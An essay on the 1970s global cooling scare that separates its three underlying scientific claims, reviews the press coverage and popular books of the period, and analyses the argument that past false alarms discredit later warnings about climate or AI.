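# The 1970s Global Cooling Scare and What It Shows About Later Warnings of Catastrophe

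## The cooling scare and the argument built on it

In the 1970s, some newspapers, magazines and popular books reported that the Earth was cooling, and some suggested that a new ice age might be coming. *Newsweek* printed the best-remembered article in April 1975. Temperatures stopped falling around the middle of the decade and later rose. By 1980, scientists generally thought warming was more likely, because burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air. Since at least 1991, writers have cited the episode as a reason to doubt warnings about global warming, and some people now use it the same way against warnings about artificial intelligence.

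People used the phrase "global cooling" for three different claims: that average temperatures had fallen since about 1940, that pollution would push them down further, and that the present warm period between ice ages would end. Each had its own evidence and time scale, and a scientist could accept one and doubt another.

### Three claims under one name

In 1963 J. Murray Mitchell, an American government meteorologist, combined records from nearly 200 weather stations and found that the world had warmed from the 1880s to about 1940 and had cooled since. Douglas (1975), in *Climate Change*, an article for the magazine *Science News*, gave one estimate for the Northern Hemisphere: a rise of about 1.1°C between 1885 and 1940, then a drop of some 0.6°C. By the early 1970s most researchers accepted that the world had been cooling, but they could not explain why, so three decades of cooling were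 a poor guide to what would happen next. C. C. Wallén of the World Meteorological Organization told Douglas that he thought the cooling was real and unlikely to reverse soon, but that he did not think anyone knew enough about its causes to extrapolate from it.

The claim about pollution was a forecast about the effect of aerosols, which are fine particles and droplets suspended in the air, many of them from burning fuel. Most aerosols cool the surface by reflecting sunlight back to space, although dark particles can absorb sunlight and have the opposite effect. A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance that pushes its temperature up or down. Extra carbon dioxide is a warming forcing because it traps heat that would otherwise escape, while extra aerosols are, on the whole, a cooling forcing. Industry produces both, so the dispute was over which would have the larger effect.

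Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, argued that dust and smoke, which he called a "human volcano," were enough to account for the cooling since the 1940s. Mitchell, whose temperature record Bryson was trying to explain, calculated that the air held too few particles to have caused the cooling. Forecasts of the particles' effects covered decades, perhaps a century, and depended on how much people would pollute. In 1971, S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold rise in aerosols could be enough to trigger an ice age. This was a conditional forecast, meaning that it described what could happen if aerosols rose fourfold but did not predict that they would.

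The remaining claim came from geology. For at least the last million years, ice sheets have repeatedly spread over the northern continents and shrunk back, in a cycle of roughly 100,000 years. The warm intervals between glaciations, called interglacials, last thousands of years, and people are living in one now. The National Research Council's *Energy and Climate* (1977) stated that the last ice age, when temperatures in the middle latitudes were 5 to 10°C lower than today's, ended about 10,000 years ago. The National Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Climatic Change* (1975) estimated that the warm intervals of the past 150,000 years had lasted on the order of 10,000 years. A reader who compared the two figures could conclude that the present interglacial was about due to end.

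A theory of why ice ages come and go made the idea more respectable. In 1930 the Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch had worked out how slow changes in the shape of the Earth's orbit and the tilt of its axis might set the timing of the ice ages. These orbital cycles take tens of thousands of years and alter how much sunlight reaches different parts of the globe. Few scientists believed him, partly because his dates did not match the ones geologists then accepted. New dating of old coral reefs and sea-floor mud cores changed their minds in the late 1960s and the 1970s.

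Astronomers can calculate Earth's orbit far ahead, so researchers could try to forecast the next glaciation. In 1976 James Hays and his colleagues predicted a trend towards extensive ice in the north over the next several thousand years. They specified that the forecast excluded human effects on the climate, such as those of burning fossil fuels, and that it covered only slow trends. The orbital changes behind it take 20,000 years or more, so it could not be used to predict the weather in 1990 or 2050. Later, more accurate calculations put the next natural ice age tens of thousands of years away.

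### How the claims ran together

Scientists had a practical reason to keep these matters apart, because different timescales require different evidence. When the National Academy of Sciences panel began work in 1972, it divided itself into three groups: one for changes over months to a decade, one for changes over tens to hundreds of years, and one for everything longer. Evidence for the first comes from thermometers, for the second from historical records and stand-ins such as tree rings, and for the third from geological deposits. The panel wrote that ice sheets take thousands of years to grow, and that the more immediate concern was lasting change in temperature and rainfall where the world grows its food.

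Douglas began his magazine article with the frozen harbour of New York in the winter of 1780–81, then described the drop in temperature since 1940. Citing the academy's report, he told readers that "a full-blown 10,000-year ice age" was a real possibility. He also included Wallén's caution and Schneider's estimate that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by half a degree by the end of the century, and he wrote that climatologists could not agree whether the overall human effect would be heating or cooling. The article is fairly careful, but it had no divisions to keep these points separate. A hurried reader could easily have joined them into one story, in which the planet was already cooling, pollution was making it worse and the glaciers would soon advance.

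Scientists sometimes confused the time scales too. The academy's study, as quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026), allowed "a finite probability" of serious worldwide cooling within the next hundred years. Some researchers also read cores from lake beds and ice sheets as hints that severe cold could set in within a century. Journalists were therefore not entirely to blame for confusing the slow orbital forecast with one for the near future, since some scientists did think, on thin evidence, that the climate might change suddenly.

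### Bad harvests, hard winters and a young science

Problems with the food supply made cooling an urgent subject for newspaper readers, few of whom would have paid attention to a drop of half a degree over thirty years by itself. In 1972 drought cut the Soviet grain harvest to 168 million tonnes, from 181 million the year before. The Soviet government turned to imports, and in July and August it bought 440 million bushels of American wheat, about 30 per cent of annual American production. The Indian monsoon also failed that year, and Peru's fisheries collapsed during an El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific. In the United States, a very wet autumn left maize and soybeans rotting in the fields.

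World cereal production fell by 2.2 per cent that year, according to United Nations figures reported in *The Bryson synthesis* (Naylor, 2023). It was the first substantial drop in over a decade, and the world's grain reserves came to only a few per cent of what people ate in a year. Food price inflation in the United States rose from 9.1 per cent in March 1973 to 17.2 per cent by October, and world food prices reached a record high in 1974. The Sahel, the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, had been in drought since 1968. Nobody knows how many people died there, but reasonable estimates run from 18,000 to 500,000.

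Naylor, a historian of science, argues that these disasters did not at first make people think about the climate. The Sahel drought became news because of the photographs of starving people, the Soviet harvest because of a scandal over how American officials and grain companies had handled the sale, and the wet American autumn because of its effect on prices. Aid officials treated the drought as a run of bad years that would soon end. In Naylor's account, it was largely Bryson who linked the events by presenting them as signs of a lasting change, first in a paper of August 1973 and then before a United States Senate subcommittee that October.

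Bryson told the senators that a slight increase in the temperature contrast between the equator and the poles would push the monsoon rains south, away from the Sahel, and that carbon dioxide and dust might both contribute to this. He said the quarrel over warming and cooling "misses the main point", which was where the rain fell. He also told them that northern temperatures would probably keep falling for at least four decades. Naylor points out that the two arguments are hard to combine, since one relied on past patterns repeating and the other on unprecedented pollution. Still, much of the fear in these years was about famine, with temperature a secondary concern.

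Cold weather also helped the scare spread. The winters of 1972 and 1973 were unusually severe in Asia and parts of North America, just as the first satellite records were showing more snow and ice across the Northern Hemisphere. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) credits those winters with bringing the issue to public attention. The eastern United States had another severe winter in 1976–77. But weather can't be the whole explanation. The winter of 1978–79 was the coldest on record for the United States, and by then nearly every climate article in the *New York Times* was about warming, according to the American Institute of Physics history.

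Reporters who wanted an expert to explain all this had no settled profession to call. An online exhibit from the American Institute of Physics on the period's research uses the term "climate scientists" only for convenience, since the researchers were meteorologists, oceanographers, physicists and atmospheric chemists, and might have described themselves that way. Peterson and colleagues compare them to the blind men who each touched a different part of an elephant. One group compiled temperature records, and a largely separate group dated the ice ages. Charles David Keeling and his colleagues had been measuring carbon dioxide in Hawaii and Antarctica since 1957, and others were building the first computer models of the atmosphere. A specialist in sea-floor mud and a specialist in carbon dioxide could give a journalist opposite answers about where the climate was heading and both be right,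 because the first was describing the next few thousand years and the second the next fifty.

Many of the scientists were frank about how little they knew. W. Lawrence Gates and Yale Mintz, who chaired the academy's panel, joked in their preface about "don't know" squared, by which they meant that the officials who would have to pay for climate research might not know that the scientists didn't know. They hoped their report would at least make officials aware of how much was unknown.

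### The argument in numbered steps

People who cite the cooling scare today are seldom interested in Soviet wheat or the tilt of the Earth's axis. They want to draw a lesson from it. Peterson and colleagues collected examples, among them a 1991 article by A. J. Bray in the journal *Policy Review*. Before accepting global warming as scientific truth, Bray told his readers, they should note that "the opposite theory was once scientific verity". The columnist George Will wrote in 2004 that "the fashionable panic was about global cooling". These are remarks rather than worked-out arguments, but the reasoning behind them is not hard to reconstruct:

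1. Scientists in the 1970s warned of an imminent ice age.
2. The warning was false.
3. The new warning is of the same kind.
4. So the new warning deserves less belief.

We can call this the argument from past false alarms. "The new warning" can be any warning the person making the argument chooses. Bray chose global warming, and others have since chosen AI.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that old journals, official reports and magazines can settle, provided that whoever checks them looks for how many scientists predicted what, and how soon they expected it. The three meanings of cooling matter a great deal here. A scientist who reported that temperatures had fallen since 1940, one who calculated the effect of four times as much haze, and one who expected glaciers within a few thousand years were all talking about cooling, but none of them was necessarily warning of an imminent ice age.

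Premise 2 is also mostly a matter of history, with some physics. Everyone agrees that no ice age arrived. But for the argument to work, a false alarm has to be a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted on the warning. If people prevented the harm, those who gave the warning were right. Telling a false alarm from an averted harm requires working out what would have happened if nobody had acted, which newspaper archives don't record. Conditional forecasts raise a similar difficulty, since the condition may never have been met.

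Premise 3 relies more on reasoning and less on history than the earlier premises. Researchers can investigate who gave the two warnings, on what evidence, and how far other experts agreed. But any two predictions of catastrophe are alike in some ways and different in others, so deciding which likenesses and differences matter takes judgement.

The step to the conclusion, line 4, is purely an inference. It assumes that the failure of one warning is evidence against others of its kind, a rule that people who use the argument rarely state. Someone could accept the whole history and still reject that rule, or accept the rule and disagree about how much it proves. "Less belief" might mean slightly lowering one's estimate of the danger or ignoring the warning altogether.

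## What newspapers and magazines printed

People who say scientists once warned of an imminent ice age usually cite magazines, mostly the same few, rather than scientific papers. Peterson and colleagues identified the five articles cited most often, all published from 1973 to 1976. The writers differed a good deal in what they predicted, how soon they expected it, and whether they attributed the prediction to a named scientist.

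### From *Science Digest* to *Science News*

The earliest article, and the one with the most alarming title, is D. Colligan's "Brace yourself for another Ice Age", which *Science Digest* published in 1973. Colligan wrote that the present interglacial was due to end "soon", but explained that on a geological scale this could mean "anything from two centuries to 2,000 years", so nobody then alive would see it. Colligan added that, according to scientists, a little more carbon dioxide in the air could cause considerable warming.

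*Time*'s *Another Ice Age?*, an unsigned article of 24 June 1974, opens with a list of freak weather: a sixth year of drought in Africa, record rains in Pakistan and Japan, dry springs in Britain, and cold winters in the American West. It reports that a growing number of scientists suspected a single "global climatic upheaval" was the cause. The proposed mechanism was a widening of the belt of cold, dry winds around each pole, which kept rain away from the southern edge of the Sahara. The wider belt also drew cold air over the western United States and pushed warm air over the north-east. The theory could therefore explain New England's unusually mild winters as well as the cold ones further west, and it is hard to think of weather that would have counted against it.

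The article put the fall in world temperature since the 1940s at about 2.7°F (1.5°C), a figure the writer called "at best an estimate". That is two and a half times the 0.6°C that Douglas gave for the Northern Hemisphere the following year. The article reported that George Kukla of Columbia University, who had worked with his wife Helena on satellite pictures of snow and ice, had found that the northern snow and ice cover grew by 12 per cent in 1971. Among the other scientists in the article, Reid Bryson blamed dust and smoke for the cooling. Donald Gilman, who ran long-range prediction at the National Weather Service, thought it might be temporary. Kenneth Hare, a Toronto climatologist, worried about food and doubted that the world could sustain its population through more than three years like 1972 in a row.

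None of them forecast an ice age in the article. That warning came from unnamed "climatological Cassandras". The writer also cited unnamed scientists who had calculated that a 1 per cent drop in the sunlight reaching the ground could tip the planet into an ice age "within only a few hundred years". That forecast was conditional, and the writer called poor harvests the more immediate danger. The article does not mention carbon dioxide, but *Weather Change*, which *Time* also published that year as part of a special section, explained how the gas warms the Earth and reported that both Gilman and J. Murray Mitchell thought the cooling might be a random fluctuation.

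The *Science News* article of 1 March 1975 was calmer than the magazine's cover, which showed ice overwhelming a city. Douglas compared climatologists to squirrels woken from hibernation, some of whom had rushed out with "instant pronouncements of impending doom" while others hid behind the difficulty of their subject. He warned that the change to an ice age could be fairly sudden, taking "a matter of centuries" once it began, but he gave no date for its start.

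*Fire and Ice* (2006), a report by the Business & Media Institute, an American group that promotes free enterprise, later quoted the article selectively. It includes the statement that the cooling "will not soon be reversed", a summary of what Wallén had told Douglas, but leaves out Wallén's warning against extrapolation, which comes just before it.

### Nine paragraphs in *Newsweek*

*Newsweek*'s *The Cooling World* (1975) is the most famous of the five and one of the shortest. Peter Gwynne, the magazine's science editor, wrote it for the 28 April issue. It filled only page 64 and was not the cover story, as *Scientific American*'s *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be* confirms.

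Gwynne began by reporting "ominous signs" that the weather was changing in ways that could drastically reduce food production, perhaps within ten years. He expected Canada and the Soviet Union to suffer most, along with the countries that depend on the monsoon. His second paragraph gives the evidence, which he said was accumulating so fast that meteorologists could hardly keep up. England's growing season had shortened by about two weeks since 1950, reducing grain production by up to 100,000 tons a year. Temperatures near the equator had risen by a fraction of a degree. In April 1974, 148 tornadoes had killed more than 300 Americans. This is odd evidence for global cooling, because the first item concerns a single country, the second is a warming, and the third is one outbreak of storms.

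The sentence that people remember is in the third paragraph. Gwynne first wrote that the climate "seems to be cooling down", and that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the trend and about its effects on local weather. He then wrote that they were "almost unanimous" that the trend would reduce farm output "for the rest of the century". The near-unanimity he reported was therefore about harvests over the next 25 years, not about an ice age or how far temperatures would fall. His sentence also assumes a temperature forecast, that the cooling would last long enough to hurt farmers until 2000, but he didn't report that anyone had been asked about it.

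Later writers have misreported this sentence, including some who wanted to correct the record. El-Hai (2017), in an essay that rejects the idea of a cooling consensus, wrote that Gwynne's meteorologists were almost unanimous that the planet was getting colder. The fact-checking site Snopes misquoted "the rest of the century" as "the next century", which changes the period from 25 years to 100.

Gwynne named four scientists. Mitchell had found a drop of half a degree in the Northern Hemisphere between 1945 and 1968. Kukla had seen a sudden increase in snow cover in the winter of 1971–72. Bryson put the difference between the warmest eras and the great ice ages at about seven degrees, and said the recent decline had taken the planet about a sixth of the way toward an ice age. James McQuigg, of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said the world's food system was much more sensitive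 to the weather than it had been five years earlier. The first three were describing what had already happened, McQuigg was talking about farming, and none of them forecast temperatures. Mitchell's and Bryson's figures are also hard to reconcile, because a sixth of seven degrees is more than twice the drop Mitchell found, and Gwynne gave no units for either.

The nearest thing to a temperature forecast is in the seventh paragraph, where unnamed meteorologists describe the results of a possible "return to the norm of the last century", meaning the nineteenth. They expected weaker westerly winds and stagnant air, which would bring more droughts, floods, long freezes and late monsoons. Gwynne mentioned the great ice ages only for comparison and did not predict another. He quoted the National Academy of Sciences on how little anyone understood their causes. Like the *Time* article of the year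 before, his does not mention carbon dioxide. He ended by complaining that governments would not take even simple measures such as storing food.

### The same magazines on warming

The last of the five articles is the most balanced, and a reader who finished it would have had no reason to think that scientists expected an ice age. *National Geographic* published "What's happening to our climate?", by a writer named Matthews, in November 1976. Peterson and colleagues summarise the views it gave from four scientists on the coming decades. Bryson expected dust and smoke from a growing population to cool the Earth. Willi Dansgaard of the University of Copenhagen thought Europe might cool if its climate did follow Greenland's with a delay of 250 years, but he warned that pollution could "completely change the picture". Mitchell, who had discovered the cooling trend, now said that carbon dioxide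 might be having a warming effect. Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia, thought that rapid warming might be about to start and could make the world warmer by 2000 than at any time in the past thousand years.

In 1975 the *New York Times* reported on both possible cooling and signs of warming in articles by the same reporter, Walter Sullivan. On 21 May it printed his long article under the headline "Scientists Ask Why World Climate Is Changing; Major Cooling May Be Ahead". A second version of the headline described a major cooling as "widely considered to be inevitable". In his much more cautious opening paragraph, Sullivan wrote that scientists were sure the climate was changing, but that the direction and the reasons were "subjects of deepening debate". On 14 August the paper printed another of his articles under the headline "Warming Trend Seen in Climate; Two Articles Counter View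 That Cold Period Is Due".

*Science* had published one of the two articles, Broecker's, six days earlier. *Climatic change* (1975) also made a conditional forecast, arguing that if man-made dust was unimportant, the cooling would give way within about a decade to a pronounced warming. Sullivan's cooling article ran to 2,828 words, nearly four times the 759 of the warming article, but neither made the front page.

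*A stroll through the New York Times Archives*, compiled by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank sceptical of global warming, lists old headlines and first paragraphs. The compiler was looking for embarrassing predictions and found them about both cooling and warming. In February 1976 Sullivan reported that two authorities on climate had called predictions of an impending ice age "irresponsible". In July 1977 he had a front-page story about warming, in which a panel of scientists feared that heavy use of coal would have "highly adverse consequences".

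Other magazines changed direction even faster than Sullivan. According to the American Institute of Physics history, *Business Week* wrongly reported in 1976 that the "dominant school" of scientists thought the world was getting cooler. A year later it said carbon dioxide might be "the world's biggest environmental problem". *U.S. News & World Report* made a similar change over the same period. The February 1978 cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* carried the question "Is Mankind Warming the Earth?" for a ten-page article by the climatologist William Kellogg (Drollette 2014).

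### Books, and what scientists thought of them

Books in the 1970s described a more frightening ice age than newspapers and magazines did. Nigel Calder, a respected British science journalist, presented a two-hour television film on the weather in November 1974 and wrote a companion book, *The Weather Machine*. A short part of the book described a "snowblitz", in which snow would bury whole countries and billions of people would starve. Calder wrote that the new ice age "could in principle start next summer" or, if not then, at some point in the coming century. Elsewhere he listed the threat of an ice age alongside nuclear war as a likely source of mass death.

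Scientific reviewers were unimpressed. Helmut Landsberg, a climatologist, complained that Calder quoted his favourite scientists at length and then protected himself with a sentence at the end admitting that others disagreed. He also found a formidable amount of "half-digested meteorology" in the book. Kellogg wrote that even a non-expert would notice that D. S. Halacy, in a later book, had "blurred his timescales cleverly", as Calder had, so that an ice age seemed a decade or so away, or a century with luck.

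Lowell Ponte went further in *The Cooling* (1976). He told readers that they might see the start of the next great ice age, and that without proper measures the cooling would bring "world famine, world chaos, and probably world war" by 2000. According to Peterson and colleagues, he struggled to find any good source for his predictions. Bryson, the scientist most closely associated with cooling, wrote the preface, but warned in it that "there are very few pages that, as a scientist, I could accept" without questioning their accuracy, precision or balance. The book is therefore poor evidence of what scientists were predicting, although many readers may not have seen Bryson's warning.

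There was alarmism about heat too. Howard Wilcox's *Hothouse Earth* (1975), published a year before Ponte's book, described both polar ice caps melting. The film *Soylent Green* (1973) showed the Earth of 2022 as a wasteland dried out by the greenhouse effect. Stephen Schneider's *The Genesis Strategy* (1976), by contrast, argued for building up food reserves against any change in the climate, without predicting whether it would warm or cool.

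In a review, John Gribbin warned that a casual reader of *Climates of Hunger* (1977), by Bryson and Thomas Murray, would not get a balanced picture of the debate. In 1978, the climatologist Tom Wigley was harsher about Gribbin's own book, *The Climatic Threat*. He thought Gribbin often presented "the cautious, tentative words of others" as established fact, and that an ordinary reader had no way of knowing this.

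### The news peg and the missing dates

The way newspapers choose stories partly explains the coverage. Andrew Revkin, who reported on climate for the *New York Times*, has written of "the tyranny of the news peg". A peg is a recent event that gives an editor a reason to print a story today instead of next month. A blizzard provides one, but slow changes in the tilt of the Earth's axis and long-running scientific disagreements do not. In the 1970s, cold weather was the most convenient peg for any story about the climate.

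Most of Gwynne's evidence in *Newsweek* is recent news of this kind: the tornadoes of the previous April, a government study released the previous month, and a report from the National Academy of Sciences. Warming stories needed pegs too. Sullivan's August 1975 article followed a new paper in *Science*, and his front-page story of 1977 followed an academy press conference held during the hottest July in the United States since the 1930s. The need for a peg therefore favoured stories that matched the recent weather, whether warm or cold, and in the early 1970s the weather supplied more pegs for stories about cold.

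A news peg also makes distant changes seem closer. A writer who moves from this winter's snow to the ice ages can easily skip several thousand years without telling the reader. *Time*'s *Forecast*, published in the bitter winter of early 1977, is an example. It begins sensibly, quoting Kukla's advice that people shouldn't start worrying about an ice age just because their cars wouldn't start. It then describes the orbital cycles and the trend they implied towards a new ice age over the next 20,000 years. The next sentence is "The consequences could be catastrophic." The article goes on to discuss shorter growing seasons and a strain on supplies of coal, oil and gas. A fuel shortage in 1977 has nothing to do with a glaciation over the next 20,000 years, but the article puts them a few lines apart. It gives similar space to warming, which the writer thought could be just as disastrous.

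A reader who missed a condition could also get the timing of an ice age wrong. *Time* reported in 1974 that 1 per cent less sunlight at the Earth's surface might be enough to set one off. Ten months later *Newsweek* reported that the sunlight reaching the ground in the continental United States had fallen by 1.3 per cent between 1964 and 1972. *Time*'s threshold was for the whole Earth and *Newsweek*'s measurement covered one country over eight years, but a reader who remembered the first number might have concluded from the second that the ice age had already begun.

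Scientists contributed to the confusion. Cesare Emiliani, an oceanographer who studied past climates, thought the natural cycle would bring an ice age within the next few thousand years. He also thought human interference might upset the cycle, and in 1972 *Time* quoted him as saying that "we may soon be confronted with a runaway glaciation". The other possibility he saw was a runaway melting that would flood the coasts. James Hays, who later led the study of the orbital cycles, told readers of the *Saturday Review* in 1973 that glaciers might reach Long Island within a few centuries, far sooner than the several thousand years in his 1976 paper. By 1976 a writer for the *Saturday Evening Post* reported that some scientists believed the glaciers might return "within our lifetime". The American Institute of Physics history calls this "pure scientific nonsense". Bryson, whose work the press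 used freely in such stories, told a Congressional hearing that year that he was probably "the most misquoted climatologist in the United States".

### How large the scare was

No one seems to have systematically counted how many articles of this kind there were. A researcher could do so by choosing a set of newspapers and magazines, reading every article on climate they printed from 1970 to 1979, and recording what each one predicted, how soon and on whose authority. Fleck and Connolley (2008) complained in *The global cooling mole* that people had conducted the whole argument through "competing anecdotes". With Thomas Peterson, they set out to replace the anecdotes with a count, but they counted only scientific papers, saying there were too many newspaper articles to assess adequately.

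Writers on both sides have given vague quantities instead of counts. El-Hai mentions "scores" of cooling articles, and the podcast Skeptoid "a huge number". The Business & Media Institute describes its report as an extensive analysis of press coverage since the late 1800s, but supports its case with striking examples and no totals. Many of the examples are real. In January 1970 the *Washington Post* told its readers to "get a good grip on your long johns". *Fortune* called the cooling "very bad news indeed" in February 1974 and quoted Bryson on the prospect of a billion people starving. *Village Magazine* (2017) adds headlines about a new ice age from the *Los Angeles Times* in 1971 and 1972 and the *Chicago Tribune* in 1974. A list like this proves that leading papers ran such stories over several years, but it can't show what share of their climate coverage the stories made up, because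 whoever compiles it leaves out the stories that don't fit.

The closest thing to a count is an informal one by Spencer Weart, the historian who wrote the American Institute of Physics account. He counted the articles listed under global temperature change in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of American magazines, and found about three a year before the mid-1970s and more than twenty a year at the peak. Up to 1977 he found the warnings split roughly evenly between heating and cooling, and after that nearly all were about heating. If that even split held at the peak, American magazines together printed roughly ten cooling warnings a year.

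Weart's count is useful but limited evidence. He judged the articles by their titles because, he reasonably assumed, most people read only the title. The *Science Digest* piece therefore counts as a warning to prepare for an ice age, even though the article put the ice age beyond the lifetime of every reader. The index covers magazines, so the count leaves out newspapers and television. It also gives a paragraph on an inside page the same weight as a cover story. For now, the evidence for the size of the scare consists of examples and this one rough count.

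There is a little evidence of how people reacted to the coverage at the time. In April 1975, two weeks before the *Newsweek* article, an item in the *New York Times* listed "an ice age caused by air pollution" among environmental warnings so numerous that "one tends to become inured". In August Sullivan referred to "widely publicized predictions" of a worsening climate. So a regular reader of a serious newspaper had probably heard of the idea, and may have been tired of it. Pollsters never asked whether people were frightened, and Weart found no sign of panic or even much anxiety. He contrasts this with the alarm about spray cans, whose propellant gases damage the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Nearly three-quarters of Americans in a survey had heard of that issue, and people boycotted the cans and wrote to their representatives.

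### Whether it deserves the name

To count as a scare, the coverage should at least have led ordinary readers to expect serious harm within their lifetimes or soon after, and to believe that scientists in general expected it. It should also have been common or prominent enough for many people to see it.

The five magazine articles mostly fail this test on the question of an ice age. Colligan ruled one out in any reader's lifetime. The 1974 *Time* article comes closest, since it described a possible ice age within a few hundred years, but the writer attached a condition and gave no names. Douglas gave no date and included Wallén's caution, although his magazine's cover might have frightened someone who saw it on a news-stand. Gwynne did not predict an ice age, and Matthews, in *National Geographic*, presented cooling and warming side by side. Calder's and Ponte's works do pass on harm and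 timing, as do a few magazine pieces such as the one in the *Saturday Evening Post*. Calder's film was an isolated case and reached only the minority who watched educational television. Not all reviewers noticed Ponte's book, and most of those who reviewed it dismissed it.

The articles gave readers much more reason to expect hunger than glaciers. Gwynne told a mass readership that harvests might start to fall within ten years, that famines could be catastrophic and that meteorologists were almost unanimous about the damage to farming. The *Time* and *Fortune* articles carried similar warnings and quoted Hare and Bryson by name, at a time when grain prices were high and people were starving in the Sahel. These warnings amounted to a scare by any ordinary standard, although Gwynne's appeared only on page 64. A reader who took them seriously in 1975 would have expected hunger by about 1985.

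## What scientists knew about cooling, pollution and ice ages

The drop in temperature that *Time* and *Newsweek* reported was real, at least in the Northern Hemisphere, where most of the thermometers were. Scientists disagreed about its cause, and they had too few readings from the Southern Hemisphere to know whether the whole world had cooled. Their work on pollution and the ice ages was newer, and they revised much of it within a few years.

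### Where the thermometers were

Mitchell averaged station readings by bands of latitude for his 1963 series and updated the work in 1972. According to NASA Earth Observatory, his collection was the most complete of the late 1960s but included only stations in the Northern Hemisphere, though Peterson and colleagues describe his 1963 series as global. Either way, it was weak evidence about the Southern Hemisphere.

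Estimates of the cooling varied. In *Carbon Dioxide and its Role in Climate Change*, Benton (1970) reported that the Earth's mean temperature fell by 0.3 to 0.4°C between 1940 and 1970, after a rise of about 0.6°C since 1880. By those figures, the Earth was still warmer in 1970 than in 1880. Douglas's larger estimate of 0.6°C of cooling covered only the Northern Hemisphere.

In 1976 P. E. Damon and S. M. Kunen looked at the southern stations separately and found that they had been warming. They took this as evidence that pollution had caused the northern cooling, because industry gave off far more smoke and haze in the north. Other scientists objected that there were too few southern records to support the argument. The objection was fair, but it applied equally to claims that the whole world had cooled.

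In 1981, Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published a global temperature record in which the world warmed by 0.2°C between the mid-1960s and 1980, and by 0.4°C over the previous century. If that is right, the planet as a whole had stopped cooling about ten years before the *Newsweek* article, although northern temperatures began rising later. Present-day records, which cover the oceans and the Southern Hemisphere much better, show that global temperatures fell by only about a tenth of a degree after the early 1940s.

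### Bryson, Mitchell and the haze

Bryson became interested in dust in 1962, when he flew across India and could not see the ground even though there were no clouds. He later saw similar haze over Brazil and Africa. He decided that it came from farmers burning fields and from overgrazed land turning to desert. Local meteorologists had taken the haze for granted and not studied it, according to AIP's *Aerosols* (2026), a chapter of the American Institute of Physics history.

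In December 1968 Bryson and Mitchell sat on the same panel at a symposium in Dallas. Bryson showed a chart in which dust in the Caucasus had risen along with Soviet economic output over three decades. The chart impressed his colleagues, but it was weak evidence for a worldwide effect, because it covered only one region and many other things also increased in the Soviet Union over those years. Bryson seems to have known this, since he and a co-author wrote that they "would be pleased to be proved wrong" and that the problem was too important to leave to half a dozen part-time investigators.

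Mitchell thought there were too few man-made particles to explain the cooling, and he suspected volcanoes. In 1961 he had compared temperatures with the dates of eruptions and called the cooling since 1940 an "enigma", because there had been few large eruptions in that time. By 1969, six years after Mount Agung erupted in Bali, he had calculated that a few recent eruptions accounted for about two-thirds of the northern cooling. He wrote that people produced far less dust than nature did.

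Mitchell, the main opponent of Bryson's explanation, disagreed with him less about the future. He calculated that if pollution kept growing exponentially, carbon dioxide would warm the world by about 1°C by 2000, but the effect of the particles would then exceed that of carbon dioxide and cause accelerating cooling. He therefore also thought that unchecked pollution might cool the Earth substantially in the twenty-first century.

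Later research partly supports both of them. In 1995 scientists at the Hadley Centre in Britain used a computer model of the atmosphere and oceans to simulate the previous century, once with rising carbon dioxide alone and once with industrial aerosols as well. The second run was clearly closer to the recorded temperatures. AIP treats this and related work as confirmation that pollution, and to a lesser extent volcanoes, caused the dip in northern temperatures. But modellers knew the strength of the aerosol effect so poorly that they could have unintentionally adjusted it until the results fitted.

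Bryson was right that human pollution mattered, but he had concentrated on the wrong particles. Like most people at the time, he focused on visible smoke and dust. The most important man-made aerosols for the climate are sulphates, which form when sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil combines with water vapour in the air, producing droplets about the right size to scatter sunlight. In 1976 Bert Bolin and Robert Charlson showed that sulphates were dimming the sun across much of the eastern United States and western Europe. They estimated that this cooled the Northern Hemisphere by only about a tenth of a degree, but admitted that they could be wrong by a factor of ten. In 1991 Charlson and others calculated that sulphates were roughly cancelling the warming from carbon dioxide in the Northern Hemisphere.

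### Rasool and Schneider's calculation

In April 1970 Stephen Schneider was an engineering student at Columbia University, finishing a thesis on plasma physics. On the first Earth Day, he went to hear the biologist Barry Commoner speak. Commoner told the audience that carbon dioxide would warm the Earth and particles would cool it, and that nobody knew which effect would be stronger. Schneider was taking a seminar on planetary atmospheres with S. Ichtiaque Rasool, and asked him who was working on the problem. Rasool offered him a summer job at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, as Schneider later told Chervin (2002) in *Interview of Stephen H. Schneider*.

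In July 1971 Rasool and Schneider published *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols*, the paper that people now cite most often as proof that scientists predicted an ice age. They asked whether pollution could push the Earth into a runaway change, leaving it as hot as Venus or as cold as Mars. They treated the atmosphere as a single column of air 30 kilometres high, in 60 layers, with half the sky cloudy and the surface at 15°C. The air cooled by 6.5°C with each kilometre of height until it reached −55°C, and stayed at that temperature above. They calculated that about 240 watts per square metre of heat escaped to space. A planet's temperature is steady only if it absorbs as much energy from the Sun as it loses to space, and their model was close to balance.

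They doubled the carbon dioxide in the column and repeated the calculation. Less heat escaped, so the column had to warm by 0.8°C before the outflow matched the incoming sunlight again. Eight times as much carbon dioxide warmed the column by less than 2°C. The gas absorbs heat mainly in one band of wavelengths, and once that band is nearly opaque, adding more gas has less and less effect. This diminishing effect ruled out runaway warming like that on Venus.

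The effect of aerosols was harder to work out, because particles both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Rasool and Schneider modelled a layer of them in the lowest kilometre of the air. The layer reflected some sunlight back to space but had little effect on outgoing heat. It blocked infrared radiation only about a tenth as well as it blocked visible light. It was also close to the ground, so it was nearly as warm as the ground and gave off nearly as much heat. The ground and air therefore absorbed less sunlight while losing heat at almost the same rate, and they cooled.

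The size of the cooling depended on the layer's optical thickness, which measures how much of a beam of light the particles intercept. Rasool and Schneider took the world average to be 0.1, using measurements from the cleaner parts of the United States. The particles intercept about a tenth of a vertical beam at that value and about a third at four times that value, although much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. In the model, this fourfold increase lowered the surface temperature by as much as 3.5°C.

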